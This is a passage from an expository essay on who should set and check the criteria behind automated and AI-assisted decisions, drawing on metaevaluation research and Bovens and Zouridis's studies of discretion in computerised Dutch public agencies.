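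The documentation may be the most useful part, since outsiders can't check a decision that nobody wrote down. The phrase "other applicable standards" also allows for the possibility that the JCSEE's list is incomplete.

In Wingate's *The Program Evaluation Standards Applied for Metaevaluation Purposes* (2009), ten doctoral students, ten practitioners and ten scholars used an earlier edition of the standards to rate the same ten evaluations. Agreement among the raters was uniformly low, and it was lowest on whether the evaluations had been practical and ethical. Wingate explains that the raters had only the final reports and had to guess how the evaluators had behaved.

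Stufflebeam's (2012) *Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist* breaks each of the 30 standards into ten checkpoints. This might make raters more consistent, but it also creates 300 new criteria that someone could question.

In practice, checking stops when another round doesn't seem worth the cost. Suppose one more review of the freezer checklist would cost the law firm £3,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing £200,000 of losses. The expected saving is £10,000, so the review is worthwhile. But the firm would pay for it while its clients got most of the benefit, so the firm may well stop too early.

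### Who has the right to decide

The job applicant whose seizures come on after night shifts may know less about the risk than a doctor. An AI system that could predict her seizures better than either of them would help settle how dangerous the job is, but not how much danger a salary is worth. Even if the system could work that out too, it might have no right to decide for her, because she has to live with the result and never agreed to let the system choose.

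A criterion that applies to thousands of people can't leave every choice to each of them, so someone has to make some of those choices for them. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied how computers changed who makes these choices in Dutch public agencies.

Officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused grants to students he saw arriving by car. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected the computer's decisions. After a new law in 1986, they just typed in the forms, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

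This removed a lot of prejudice, since a computer can't look out of the window to see who has a car. But someone still had to turn the law into a program, which meant choosing definitions and deciding what vague terms covered. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this gave system designers, lawyers and computing experts the kind of discretion that officials used to have. For example, the designers who programmed the rules on students' travel expenses chose an interpretation that a court later rejected.

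A mistaken definition affects everyone it covers, not just the people who deal with one unfair official. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treat the designers' power mainly as a problem of political control. People who write rubrics for widely used AI systems are in a similar position, especially when a developer trains a model on their criteria.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) looks at two later systems. In 2014, a computer made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit, and another decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns submitted each year. Programmers had added to both systems for so long that even computing experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, which left ministers little control over those rules. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve changes, but software developers largely determined which changes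 were put to them.

Published rubrics are better in this respect because anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But reading them doesn't give anyone the power to change them, and three groups have some claim to that power.

The people who write the criteria, and the companies that employ them, usually know the subject best and can be held responsible for mistakes. If customers can easily go elsewhere, it seems reasonable to let a company decide what its product should do. The case for leaving the decision to those who write the criteria is much weaker when people can't refuse the system, as with a benefits office. It is also weaker for questions of priority, such as how many daily pills a lower risk of stroke is worth, because medical training gives a physician no special right to answer them for someone else.

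The people affected have the best claim to decide such trade-offs in their own lives, but they may be wrong about the facts, disagree with one another, or want something that harms other people. They may also have no general principles to offer, so one form of reflective equilibrium asks the public only about particular cases and leaves the theory to philosophers. A hospital could similarly show patients two treatment plans and ask which they would choose, instead of asking them to weight criteria.

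Public bodies can protect people outside the conversation, such as an honest applicant competing with someone who has a false diploma. They can also settle disagreements that would otherwise never end, and voters can replace the politicians in charge. But politicians often don't understand the systems they approve. Zouridis and colleagues cite a Dutch parliamentary inquiry as evidence that political control of government computing was still quite limited.

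Dividing the work makes sense. For a blood-sugar target, physicians could estimate the benefits and harms at each level, and each patient could use those estimates to choose a personal goal. If an insurer wanted a single target for measuring doctors, a panel of patients could help set it, and a public body could require the insurer to publish its reasons and make exceptions. NCQA, which added the 7% measure, is not a public body, and most of the patients whose treatment the measure might affect had probably never heard of NCQA.

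Bovens and Zouridis suggest several ways to give people like those patients more influence. Parliament could review how designers translate a law into a program, and agencies could publish their decision rules and consult panels of users. Hardship clauses would let officials depart from a rule when it produces an obviously unjust result. An agency could also promise that a staff member will look at anyone's case individually on request.

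These arrangements don't show that the final decision is correct, and someone can always question the authority of a parliament or a panel. But a patient doesn't have to resolve that question before asking for an exception, and a series of similar requests would give the public body a good reason to reconsider the target.
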